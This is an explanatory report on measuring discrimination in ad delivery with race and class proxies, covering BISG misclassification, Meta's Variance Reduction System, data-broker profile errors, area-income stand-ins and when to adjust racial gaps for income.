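*STRATA* (2025), a paper on inferring race for fair-lending work, cites average accuracy for BISG in the low to mid 80s (percent). Accuracy differs widely between groups. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, compared BISG's most probable race with the race voters stated in the 2018 files of Florida and North Carolina. Their version used surname, political party and census tract (an area of a few thousand people).

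| Race stated by the voter | Wrongly classified, Florida | Wrongly classified, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Black | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 34.0% |
| Other | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| All voters | 15.1% | 15.4% |

The overall error rate is low mainly because most voters are white and BISG classifies white voters well. Labelling every voter white would be wrong only 35% of the time in Florida and 29% in North Carolina.

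A single accuracy figure for one group can also be misleading. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, applied BIFSG to 1.85 million voters in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes. They give the accuracy for Black voters as 73.9%, but this is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. According to the counts in the same table, the method found only 64.7% of the Black voters and labelled 32.3% of them white. An auditor building a list of Black users needs both the 73.9% and the 64.7% figures to know how many people on the list are Black and how many Black people it leaves out.

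### The people BISG misses

BISG's errors are not random, which makes an error rate of a third harder to handle. Argyle and Barber found that the error rate for Black voters rose steeply with the median income of their census tract. BISG misclassified close to half of the Black voters in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of those in the wealthiest tracts. For white voters, the error rate fell with income and was highest in the poorest tracts. It rose more gently with income for Hispanic voters, and was around 50% for Asian voters at most income levels.

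Neighbourhood 2 in the worked example shows why. Many Black and white Americans share surnames such as Brown and Johnson, so BISG has to rely on the address to tell them apart. It then tends to assign people to the majority group in their neighbourhood. Argyle and Barber find that BISG misclassifies "local minorities", people who differ in race from most of their neighbours, much more often than others. A Black family in a rich, mostly white suburb is a typical case. Hispanic and Asian surnames tend to be more distinctive, so the address matters less. Women from minority groups are harder to classify than men, probably because more women change their surname when they marry, sometimes to one typical of another group.

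BISG therefore selects an unrepresentative set of Black people. In North Carolina, voters who identified themselves as Black lived in tracts with a median income of $48,435, compared with $41,193 for voters whom BISG labelled Black. Of the voters who identified themselves as Black, 58% lived in tracts where Black people were not the largest group, compared with 33% of those whom BISG labelled Black. If an auditor uses these labels to build a Black list and a white list, the lists will differ more in income and segregation than Black and white people do.

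Argyle and Barber reduced the problem by feeding BISG's probabilities into a second model, along with facts about each voter and neighbourhood, and training it on Florida voters whose race was on record. In North Carolina, which was not in the training data, the error rate for Black voters fell from 34.1% to 27.1%, while the rate for white voters rose from 6.9% to 8.3%. The model depends on names, places and race being related in the same way where it is used as in Florida. An auditor in New York would have to assume this, because she has no records of race to check it against.

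### One label or a set of probabilities

BISG estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. The auditor can then give each person a single label, either the most probable race or any race whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. Or she can keep the probabilities, so that someone with a 20% chance of being Black counts as a fifth of a Black person in her totals.

Suppose 100 people with the shared surname live in neighbourhood 2. If the probabilities are right, 20 of them are Black. With a 50% threshold, the auditor counts no Black people and 100 white people. If she adds up the probabilities instead, she counts 20 Black people and 80 white people, which are the correct totals, though she still doesn't know which 20 people are Black. Keeping the probabilities avoids some labelling errors, but not errors from BISG's assumption or poor census data. Argyle and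 Barber advise researchers that probabilities may be better for some purposes.

An outside auditor of an ad platform usually has to give each person a single race label instead of working with the probabilities that they belong to each race. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) give two reasons in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*. The auditor has to upload lists of people, and a person is either on a list or not. The platform also reports only how many people saw the ad, not which ones, so she can't look up their probabilities.

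When Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) was applied to 100,000 North Carolina voters with a 50% threshold, 47% of the people it labelled Black were white and 3% belonged to another group. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to another group. If an auditor used these labels to build two lists of 15,000 people, the "Black" list would contain about 7,460 Black people and 7,090 white people, and the "white" list about 12,360 white people and 2,160 Black people. Any difference in how a platform treats the two races would look smaller when measured with these lists.

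Those figures also show that the probabilities were too high for this population. If they had been accurate, more than half of the people above a 50% threshold would have been Black. The result is much worse than the 74% in Xin and colleagues' data, perhaps partly because Xin and colleagues also used first names. Imana and colleagues sensibly recommend that auditors measure the error again for each method and place.

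A higher threshold makes the labels more reliable but leaves more people unlabelled. The people it labels Black are also even less typical of Black people as a whole, because a larger share of them live in segregated neighbourhoods. For example, someone with the surname shared equally by Black and white people reaches a 90% probability of being Black only in a place like neighbourhood 1, where two thirds of the residents are Black.

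### How Meta uses BISG to adjust delivery

In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act through its targeting tools and its delivery system, and the two sides filed a settlement the same day. According to Reuters (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. Meta also stopped offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and built the Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case.

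Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the system works. It first estimates what an even audience would look like. It takes the people who fit the advertiser's target audience and have seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days, and calculates each group's share of all the ads they saw. Meta uses a sample for this, with a target size of 6,000 people. Once the new ad is running, the system calculates each group's share of that ad's impressions and compares the two sets of shares:

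variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of this ad's impressions − share of all ads' impressions|

"Variance" here means half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the ad's impressions and its share of the eligible audience's impressions, not the usual statistical measure. If the eligible audience's impressions are 15% Black, 20% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% other, and the ad's are 25%, 20%, 45% and 10%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 0 + 10 + 0), or 10%. A tenth of the ad's impressions would have to go to different groups for the shares to match.

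Users tell Meta their gender, but Meta estimates their race from their surnames and ZIP codes, using BISG with a 50% threshold. This method will often count a Black user in a mostly white ZIP code as white. If Meta showed a housing ad to fewer of these users than to their white neighbours, the measured variance would not change, because the method would count both groups as white. It is therefore likely to miss unequal treatment of Black people who live in mostly white areas.

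Meta also adds random noise to each group's impression count before calculating the variance. This technique, called *differential privacy*, is meant to stop anyone from working out facts about an individual from the totals. Meta has not published how much noise it adds or how often. Imana and colleagues question the need for the noise, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can run BISG themselves. The noise also makes the system harder to check, because if an outsider finds a discrepancy, Meta could say the noise caused it.

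When the variance is too high, the system changes how much the ad bids for particular users. Suppose an ad is worth 10 cents in an auction for someone in a group that has seen too little of it, and a rival ad is worth 12 cents. If the system raises the bid by 30%, the ad is worth 13 cents and wins. The system can also lower bids for people in groups that have seen too much of the ad. The software that adjusts bids doesn't receive anyone's estimated race. It uses the latest noisy measurement of variance and an embedding of the user, and was trained on past data to choose changes that are likely to reduce the variance.

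The settlement required that, among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 81% have a variance by estimated race of 10% or less and 61% have a variance of 5% or less. The corresponding targets for gender were 91.7% and 84.5%. An outside firm, Guidehouse, reviewed Meta's sampling, its use of BISG and its calculations. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied every four months and ran no ads of its own. It acknowledged that the choice of BISG threshold could affect the results, but considered 50% reasonable because that was accepted practice.

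### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the system with an ordinary advertiser's account. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switched the system on, and once without the label. Advertisers have to label real housing ads, so the researchers used six other ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each version ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and gender. The researchers repeated each test on three lists, separately for race and gender, which made 36 pairs of ads.

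Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender was below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even without the system.

The researchers used voters' self-reported race, which they identified from viewers' locations, as earlier audits had done. Their results therefore show that a system steered by BISG reduced a skew in recorded race, not just in its own estimates. This is good evidence that BISG can be accurate enough to correct a large skew between Black and white users in North Carolina, even if it misclassifies many individuals.

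The baseline in the test is partly circular. Outsiders can't see Meta's target shares, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the results of the ads run with the system on. This makes those ads look close to the target almost by definition. But the average was 42% Black, and the researchers separately estimated that 43% of the accounts Meta had matched to the lists were Black, so the baseline is probably about right.

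With the correction system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, whose audience was disproportionately Black and female without the system, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. Imana and colleagues call this *levelling down*, because the groups become more equal without either seeing more of the ad.

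In the vast majority of tests, dividing the $20 equally among separate ads for Black women, Black men, white women and white men reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Advertisers could rarely do this themselves because they would need to know everyone's race in advance, but Meta could do it with the estimates it already has.

The settlement's targets had other weaknesses. They were based on impressions instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each saw once and one woman saw 100 times would have had no variance by gender. They also gave every ad above the minimum size the same weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers say the terms allowed this,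 but they have no evidence that Meta did it.

Meta extended the system to job and credit ads voluntarily, without any targets from the settlement. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% with no label. The comparison covers only one product on three lists, and the researchers added the job and credit versions later, so conditions may have changed between runs. Still, the results suggest the system did much less where Meta had no legal duty to meet a target.

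After the two sides agreed on the targets, the Justice Department told the court that the settlement would run for its extended term, which ended in June 2026. Unless the court has extended it again, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system, meet the targets or pay for an outside review. Correcting housing ads would then be voluntary, as it is for job and credit ads.

### Labels based on online behaviour

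BISG needs a name and an address, but a platform can also infer race from what people do online. Facebook's "ethnic affinity" labels, including the "African American" category that Zang tested against voter records, were based on the pages and posts people engaged with. Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, studied the labels while advertisers could still buy access to them.

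For a week in August 2017, researchers ran ads for a government website about federal careers, aimed at people in their twenties. They bought separate ads for users whom Facebook had labelled African American, Asian American or Hispanic, and for users with none of these labels. The ads reached more than 531,000 people in 192 television markets. Facebook reported where each ad had appeared, so the researchers could compare the results with the census.

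The labels that Facebook's software inferred from users' behaviour closely matched census data on where racial groups live. Ads for the African American label reached more people in markets with more Black residents, even after the researchers adjusted for total population, and the same was true of the other labels and their groups.

The one systematic departure was in the 16 states where slavery had been legal at the start of the Civil War (counting West Virginia, then part of Virginia) and the District of Columbia. Relative to the Black population, ads for the African American label reached more people there, by about 0.2 people a day per thousand Black residents, compared with an average of 2.3. The other labels showed no such increase. Ads for African American users did not cost less per click in former slave states, so cheaper advertising is an unlikely explanation.

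The gap was wider in Facebook's estimates of how many people had the label, which the researchers collected in August 2019. The estimates came to 134% of the Black population of the same age in the former slave states and 88% elsewhere. The 88% figure is somewhat too low, because the researchers counted a group as zero when Facebook gave no estimate, which happened more often outside the former slave states.

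Matthew and colleagues attribute the difference to how much distinctive content people engage with. Facebook gave each page a score for how much more popular it was with a particular audience than with users in general. WaveBuilder, a brand of products for a hairstyle worn mostly by Black men, scored 212 among Black men in their early twenties, so it was 212 times as popular with them as with the average user. Former slave states had more high-scoring pages for Black audiences, and those pages had larger followings relative to the Black population. Matthew and colleagues argue that where Black people make up a large share of the population, they are more likely to form communities with shared interests, which show more clearly in what they like.

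The regional difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the Black share of each market's population, but not when they accounted for unemployment, education or low incomes. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Only former slave states had markets that were more than 20% Black, so the researchers can't fully separate the effect of population share from other features of those states. They acknowledge that they could not test the mechanism directly.

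Another problem is that they counted labels without knowing the race of any labelled person. They conclude that Facebook was better at identifying Black users in former slave states, but a label that covers 134% of a population must include people from outside it or duplicate accounts. Zang found that, a few months after the 2019 estimates, the African American category in North Carolina, a former slave state, included nearly three times as many white voters as Black ones. Some of the extra people in the South may therefore have been white users who liked the same pages as their Black neighbours.

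Matthew and colleagues warn that an audit based on such labels can hide unequal treatment or show it where none exists. Suppose a platform shows a job ad to 10% of white users, 14% of well-off Black users and 6% of poorer Black users, and the two Black groups are the same size. Black users overall then see the ad as often as white users. If the labels identify only the poorer Black users, an auditor will report a gap of four percentage points between the races that does not exist. If the platform instead showed the ad to 10% of well-off Black users and 2% of poorer ones, the rate for Black users overall would be four points lower than for white users, but an auditor whose labels identified only the well-off Black users would find no gap.

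Facebook's label seems to have been skewed towards poorer places. Its extra reach in former slave states was concentrated in markets with a high share of low-income residents and absent in the others. BISG is skewed the same way. BISG uses addresses and Facebook's label used likes, but both identify Black people most easily where many other Black people live, so comparing the two might not reveal the error.

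### Regulators and race proxies

American regulators came to rely on BISG because lenders may not discriminate by race but, for most loans other than mortgages, may not ask applicants for their race either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, used BISG to look for racial disparities. In 2013 the bureau and the Justice Department reached a $98 million settlement with Ally, a car-loan company, based partly on BISG estimates, and similar cases followed from 2014 to 2016. Critics, including members of Congress, questioned whether guesses about borrowers' race could support penalties of that size. Federal courts have also accepted BISG as evidence in voting-rights cases.

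Such estimates are most useful in disparate-impact cases, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. State insurance regulators have moved the other way. Xin and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers' models and New York's guidance on insurers' use of AI both contemplate inferring race by accepted statistical methods when insurers have no record of it.

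## Class: the stand-ins and the question of adjusting for it

An auditor comparing rich and poor viewers has no equivalent of the voter file and must first decide what to measure. Moss, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*, note that there is little agreement among researchers on how to define or measure socioeconomic status.

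Income, education, occupation and wealth can rank the same person differently. A retired teacher who has paid off her house has a degree and some wealth but a modest income. An electrician without a degree may earn twice as much, and a newly qualified doctor may earn more than either but owe more than she owns. In the 2008 American data that Moss and colleagues used, 26% of people aged 25 and over had a four-year college degree, while 74% of adults owned their home. Even if every graduate owned a home, nearly half of adults were homeowners without a degree.

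The best measure of class depends on the ad. Income matters most for a credit card that requires a minimum salary, education for a master's degree, and savings for a mortgage that requires a deposit.

No public list records class for most people. American tax returns are confidential, and voter files cover race but not class. County property records show who owns a house and roughly what it is worth, but they omit renters and most debts. Researchers can ask people directly. *Young, lower-class, and algorithmically persuaded* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 16 to 25, and those from lower socioeconomic backgrounds reported seeing more ads that promised easy income. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of the ads they saw, and people may decline to answer questions about their class or exaggerate it. Most auditors would therefore need a stand-in for class.

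### Neighbourhood income

The easiest stand-in to obtain is the average income of the area where a person lives. An auditor could use census data to find the median income of each voter's ZIP code, then build one list of voters from rich ZIP codes and another from poor ones. If she drew the two lists from different regions, the platform's location column would show which list each viewer came from, as it did for race in North Carolina.

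The danger is the *ecological error*, drawing conclusions about individuals from area averages. Suppose a company advertises grocery delivery jobs. Most of its customers live in a rich ZIP code, and the platform learns that lower-income residents nearby are the most likely to click.

| | Higher-income users | Share shown the ad | Lower-income users | Share shown the ad | All users shown the ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
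| Richer ZIP code | 7,000 | 10% | 3,000 | 30% | 16.0% |
| Poorer ZIP code | 3,000 | 10% | 7,000 | 12% | 11.4% |
| Both | 10,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 17.4% | 13.7% |

The ad favoured lower-income people by 7.4 percentage points, but an auditor who sees only the totals for each ZIP code will report that it favoured better-off people by 4.6 points. This can happen because both ZIP codes contain lower-income and better-off people, so the difference between the ZIP codes need not match the difference between the two income groups.

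Real neighbourhoods are at least as mixed. Moss and colleagues compared the household incomes of American adults with the median incomes of their census tracts, which are usually smaller than ZIP codes. They classed each person and each tract as above the national midpoint or not. Using the tract's class to guess the person's was wrong for 38% of people, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Using the county's was wrong for 42%. The television markets in Meta's reports are mostly larger than counties, so an auditor who relied on them would probably misclassify even more people.

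Poverty is even harder to locate. A third of people below the official poverty line lived in tracts with less poverty than the median tract. Only about one in seven people in tracts with more poverty than the median was poor.

A finer scale doesn't help much. In *On the validity of area-based income measures to proxy household income*, Hanley and Morgan (2008) used tax data from British Columbia to sort households into ten equal-sized groups, first by their own income and then by the income of their area. The two methods put only 37% of households in the same or adjacent groups, compared with the 28% expected from random sorting.

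Public health researchers have studied how such errors affect results, because they often know a patient's address but not the patient's income. Moss and colleagues followed their sample for seven years and found that the odds of dying were about a third as high for people with household incomes above the midpoint as for everyone else (an odds ratio of 0.32). When the researchers used tract income instead, the odds ratio was 0.78, a much weaker association. The analysis controlled for county population but not for age, which may explain some of the difference. Retired people tend to have low incomes and high death rates, which would exaggerate the link between a person's own income and death.

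By contrast, an older paper, *On the Validity of Using Census Geocode Characteristics* (Geronimus, Bound and Neidert, 1995), linked two American surveys to census data and found that area measures tended to exaggerate the effects of individual traits. The results may differ because the studies made different kinds of comparison. Moss and colleagues compared people above and below a midpoint, and putting people in the wrong group dilutes that contrast. A regression that estimates an effect per dollar isn't diluted in the same way. A richer neighbourhood also tends to have better schools and more educated, wealthier residents, so a dollar of neighbourhood income can appear to matter more than a dollar of a person's own.

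Geronimus and colleagues also found that area measures were usually worse than individual ones at controlling for confounding. The size and direction of the errors varied from sample to sample, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction from health research.

The errors also differ by race. In *Differential Associations Between Family Socioeconomic Position and Neighborhood Economic Conditions Versus Safety*, Assari and Zare (2025) found that among families of American children aged 9 and 10, Black families lived in more disadvantaged neighbourhoods than white families, even after accounting for family income, education and financial hardship. Neighbourhood income will therefore tend to make a Black family look poorer than a white family in the same financial position. An auditor who uses it to match racial groups on income will often be comparing people whose incomes differ.

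### Profiles bought from data brokers

Data brokers collect and sell information about individuals, including estimates of income, education and home ownership. An auditor could buy these estimates and use them to build her lists.

Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, evaluated profiles from 15 data brokers in five field tests. People with higher incomes, and those in affluent areas, were more likely to have a profile and to have a correct one. Race, gender and type of job often mattered too, though this varied by country. The researchers link successful profiling to how long people spend online and how many devices they own, and they call the result for poorer people a "data desert". Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, although they did affect who had a profile at all.

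Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, adds that poor people's data are often fragmented as well as sparse. Data brokers combine records by matching names, addresses, phone numbers and emails. The poorest American households move often, sometimes into shelters or short-term housing, so matching by address works poorly and can leave one person with several incomplete profiles.

Tucker also describes an earlier test of brokers' data on about 35,000 survey panellists. Of the 14 brokers that guessed at gender, 12 had a guess for fewer than 7% of the panel. In slides also titled *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann and Tucker report that the guesses were right between 25.7% and 62.7% of the time, depending on the broker, and that 11 of the 14 brokers did worse than a coin toss. One broker guessed almost everybody's age group but was right only 17.8% of the time, about as often as chance.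 Those brokers were identifying people from browser cookies. Profiles based on names and addresses cover more people but still contain many errors. In *Auditing Offline Data Brokers*, Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) asked 183 American volunteers to check what brokers had supplied to Facebook about them. At least 40% of the details were "not at all accurate", and financial details could be badly wrong too.

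Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022), in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, ran a larger check on the data broker Experian. They sent it the names and addresses of 35,720 North Carolina voters, a quarter from each of four ethnic groups, with the same mix of ages in each. For $518, Experian returned the voters' ages, which the researchers compared with those in the voter file.

| Voters | Correct age | Wrong age | No match |
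|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Black | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Asian | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 23% | 27% |

Poverty widened the gaps. Experian had the right age for 67% of white voters in the ZIP codes with the least poverty, but for only 45% of Hispanic voters in the ZIP codes with the most poverty.

The researchers then used a regression to separate the influences. In a ZIP code with average poverty, a white man of average age had a 40% chance of a wrong or missing record. The chance was about 55% for a similar Hispanic man and about 46% for a similar Black man. The paper describes the Hispanic man's risk as 83% higher, but that figure is the increase in odds. Living in a ZIP code with a poverty rate 7.3 points higher raised the chance by only about 2 points. Class may matter more than this suggests, because the researchers did not know anyone's own income. Part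 of the apparent effect of ethnicity may be an effect of class that ZIP-code poverty failed to capture. The test also covered age, which is easier to get right than income.

### Errors that depend on class

Random gaps in a broker's records make an auditor's estimates less precise but do not bias them. Suppose a platform shows an ad to 20% of 1,000 better-off users and 10% of 1,000 poorer ones. If the broker has profiles for a random 60% of each group, the auditor will still find rates of about 20% and 10%. She can make up for the lost precision by studying more people.

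Now suppose the broker has profiles for 800 of the better-off users but only 400 of the poorer ones. Those 400 spend the most time online, so they see more ads. The platform shows the ad to 16% of them and to 6% of the 600 without a profile. The rate for all 1,000 poorer users is still 10%, but the auditor measures 16% and so finds a gap of 4 points instead of 10.

A larger sample from the same broker would not help her, because it would have the same fault. The direction of the error depends on facts she doesn't have. If the profiled poorer users had instead been people the platform rarely showed this kind of ad, the gap would have looked too wide. BISG has a related problem, since it misses Black people far more often in rich areas than in poor ones.

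### Viewers whom Google can't label

Google is a partial exception to the rule that platforms don't report class. According to Google's *About demographic targeting*, advertisers in the United States and about 20 other places can see results by household income. The brackets are the top 10%, 11–20%, 21–30%, 31–40%, 41–50%, the lower 50%, and "unknown". An auditor could compare how two ads reached the top tenth and the lower half, but couldn't distinguish a family just below the median from one in poverty.

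The income brackets are also guesses. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads demographics* calls household income the least accurate of Google's basic categories because Google always infers it. *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018) compared Google's labels with the answers of 501 people and found that Google often had no label but was typically right when it did. The study covered only gender and age, so it is little evidence that the income labels are accurate.

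Some people are more likely than others to fall into the "unknown" group. Besides poorer people who do little online, these include non-binary people and people who are logged out, as Corpus and Koenecke explain. Some advertisers excluded the group. The Markup's *Google Has Been Allowing Advertisers to Exclude Nonbinary People* (2021) reported that employers and landlords could tell Google not to show their ads to people of unknown gender, and Google promised to stop this.

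Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state agency that was using Google Search ads to promote help for small businesses. The agency wanted men and women to see its ads equally. The researchers say that "a significant portion" of Google Search users have no gender label, but give no figure.

The researchers used a *budget split*, which means buying separate ads for each group. Imana and colleagues also tested this method on Meta. Separate campaigns for men and women miss everyone whose gender Google lists as unknown. Google doesn't let advertisers target the unknown group alone, so the researchers added it to one gender at a time. They alternated between two pairs of campaigns. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men plus the unknown group. In the second, one targeted men and the other targeted women plus the unknown group. They did this both for ads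 aimed at clicks and for ads aimed at *conversions*, meaning further clicks on the agency's website.

| Men's share of labelled impressions | Original campaign | Campaigns for one gender only | Campaigns for one gender plus unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed for clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Aimed for conversions | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

Corpus and Koenecke call the version with unknown users a middle ground, cheaper than targeting one gender at a time and less skewed than the original. It does seem to save money, but the evidence that it reduces skew is weak. In the clicks campaign, the share of men fell by only 0.3 percentage points, and the new figure has a margin of error of 1.4 points. Men's share of spending fell more, from 56.3% to 53.2%, but women cost more to reach, so the same money bought fewer impressions among women than among men. The season may also account for some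 of the changes, since the original campaigns ran from April to November 2024 and the new ones in January and February 2025.

The intervention kept the ads open to unlabelled people, which the agency had good reason to want. But the measure of skew leaves those people out, so it can't show whether the ads reached a fair share of them, or whether poorer residents were among those who didn't see the ads.

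### Whether to adjust a racial gap for class

An auditor with a good measure of class would still have to decide whether to use it. Suppose a job ad for bus drivers can be shown to 10,000 Black and 10,000 white users, and 3,000 of the Black users and 6,000 of the white users have higher incomes. The table gives the share of each group who see the ad on two invented platforms.

| | Black, higher income | Black, lower income | White, higher income | White, lower income | All Black users | All white users |
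|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| Platform B | 13% | 13% | 16% | 16% | 13% | 16% |

On both platforms, Black users are 3 percentage points less likely to see the ad. When the auditor compares people with similar incomes, the gap disappears on platform A and stays at 3 points on platform B.

The argument for adjusting is that the two platforms behave differently and the raw gap doesn't show it. Platform A treats Black and white users with the same income identically, and Black users see the ad less only because they are more likely to have low incomes. Platform B treats people with the same income differently by race. Calling both gaps racial discrimination would be unfair to platform A's owners and would suggest the wrong remedy, since they could remove race from their system entirely without changing the result. Leaving out income would be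 omitted-variable bias.

The argument against adjusting for income is that income can be one way racial disadvantage operates. If Black people earn less partly because employers discriminated against them or their parents, a platform that shows job ads mainly to higher earners passes that disadvantage on. Adjusting for income then removes the disparity the audit was meant to detect. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) follow the legal scholar Ian Ayres in using the term *included-variable bias* for the error of controlling for something the decision had no good reason to depend on.

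Their main example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, which ruled out most of its Black employees. A regression that controlled for diplomas could have found little or no racial gap, because it would have compared Black and white workers who both had one. But the workers were challenging the diploma rule itself. The Court held that the rule was illegal because it had little to do with the job, even though the Court found no evidence that the company had meant to discriminate.

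Income on platform A is like the diploma requirement at Duke Power. Earning more does not make someone a better bus driver, so a claim of disparate impact would rest on the raw gap of 3 points. The platform's owners could object that they did not cause the difference in incomes. That would not be a defence under *Griggs*, because an employer can be liable for a needless diploma requirement even if it did not cause the difference in schooling. The objection has more force morally. Platform A's conduct is acceptable if a company is responsible only for treating like people alike, but not if access to job ads should be independent of inherited disadvantage.

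For some ads, income is a legitimate requirement. If the ad were for a credit card open only to people with higher incomes, the fair comparison would be between Black and white users who could get the card. The gap would be zero on platform A and 3 points on platform B.

| Question | What to adjust for | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Black users have less access to the job ad? (equal opportunity) | Nothing | 3 points | 3 points |
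| Do Black and white users with the same income get different treatment? (disparate treatment) | Income | 0 | 3 points |
| Do equally qualified Black users see the job ad less? (disparate impact) | Ability to do the job | 3 points | 3 points |
| Do eligible Black users see the credit card ad less? (disparate impact) | Minimum income | 0 | 3 points |

The third row assumes that people at each income level are equally likely to be able to drive a bus. The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap remaining after adjustment might come from another trait the auditor hasn't measured. Jung and colleagues note that courts deciding constitutional claims of intentional discrimination typically want both statistics and documents that reveal a motive.

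### Adjusting only for what the decision needs

Many traits are only partly legitimate grounds for a decision. A lender can learn something about risk from a ZIP code, but also a lot about race. Ayres proposed including such a trait but capping its influence at a level the decision-maker could justify. Jung and colleagues say that caps are hard to choose and defend, and propose *risk-adjusted regression* instead.

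1. Use everything known about each person, including race, to estimate how well they meet the decision's legitimate goal. For a loan, this is the chance that they will repay.
2. Compare decisions about people of different races with the same estimate, without controlling for anything else.
3. Calculate how much an unmeasured trait could change the answer.

The method was tested on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. The legitimate reason to search someone was the chance of finding a weapon. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying one. The gaps were much larger than in an ordinary regression that controlled for all the available facts, some of which had presumably affected searches but did little to predict who had a weapon.

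In the bus-driver example, suppose half the users at each income level could do the job. Everyone then gets the same estimate, so the comparison does not adjust for income and correctly shows platform A's gap as 3 points. But if 51% of higher-income users and 50% of lower-income users could do the job, the two income groups would have different estimates. Comparing people with the same estimate would then mean comparing people with the same income, and the gap would vanish. Platform A would seem fair even though it shows the ad twice as often to a group that is barely more qualified. A cap like the one Ayres proposed would catch this, provided the auditor could justify its size.

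Applying the method to ads also requires agreement on what the ad is for. Jung and colleagues designed it for decisions with a clearly measurable objective. An employer wants qualified applicants, but a platform earns money by predicting clicks. If higher-income users click more on the bus-driver ad, platform A will pass an audit that adjusts for predicted clicks but fail one that adjusts for qualifications. The 2021 audit of job ads paired jobs that needed similar skills, so it didn't have to measure qualifications.

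An outside auditor usually knows neither people's qualifications nor their incomes. Matching her Black and white lists on ZIP-code income instead would leave many differences in personal income uncorrected, and it could also hide discrimination by place. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders denied mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. A study that controlled for neighbourhood would have found that lenders treated Black and white applicants from the same area alike. Similarly, if a platform withheld a job ad from poorer ZIP codes, where more of the Black users lived, an auditor who had matched her lists on ZIP-code income would find no racial gap.

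## How errors in a proxy distort the estimates

ZIP-code income and BISG labels are wrong for many people, and the effect of those errors depends on how an auditor uses the proxy. If she uses it as a control, some of the bias from a changed audience remains in her estimate. If she uses it to sort people into groups, the estimated gap between the groups is often too small, but it can also be too large or have the wrong sign.

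### A control that is right 80% of the time

In the earlier example of omitted-variable bias, the pictures have no effect and the four-point gap in like rates comes entirely from the audience. Group A likes 30% of the ads it sees, and Group B likes 10%. Group A makes up 60% of the viewers of ad 1 and 40% of the viewers of ad 2. Suppose also that race is the only trait that matters, so controlling for viewers' actual race would remove the bias completely.

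The auditor has a proxy that labels 80% of each group correctly. The table shows her results if each ad has 1,000 viewers.

| Label | Ad | Viewers really in group A | Viewers really in group B | Like rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 480 | 80 | 27.1% |
| A | 2 | 320 | 120 | 24.5% |
| B | 1 | 120 | 320 | 15.5% |
| B | 2 | 80 | 480 | 12.9% |

Ad 1 is ahead by 2.6 points both among viewers labelled A and among those labelled B. The picture has no effect, but the auditor still finds one after controlling for "race" because viewers who share a label differ between the ads. Of the viewers labelled A, 86% really belong to group A for ad 1, but only 73% for ad 2. Statisticians call the remaining bias *residual confounding*.

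A proxy that is right 80% of the time removes only about a third of the bias because its errors shrink both parts of the omitted-variable formula. The true gap in like rates is 20 points, but the gap between viewers labelled A and those labelled B is only 12 (26% against 14%). The true imbalance between the audiences is also 20 points, but their shares of viewers labelled A differ by only 12 (56% against 44%). The labels can therefore account for only about 1.4 points of bias (12 points × 12%).

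| Accuracy of the proxy in each group | Bias left, out of 4 points |
|---|---|
| 62% | 3.8 |
| 80% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 |

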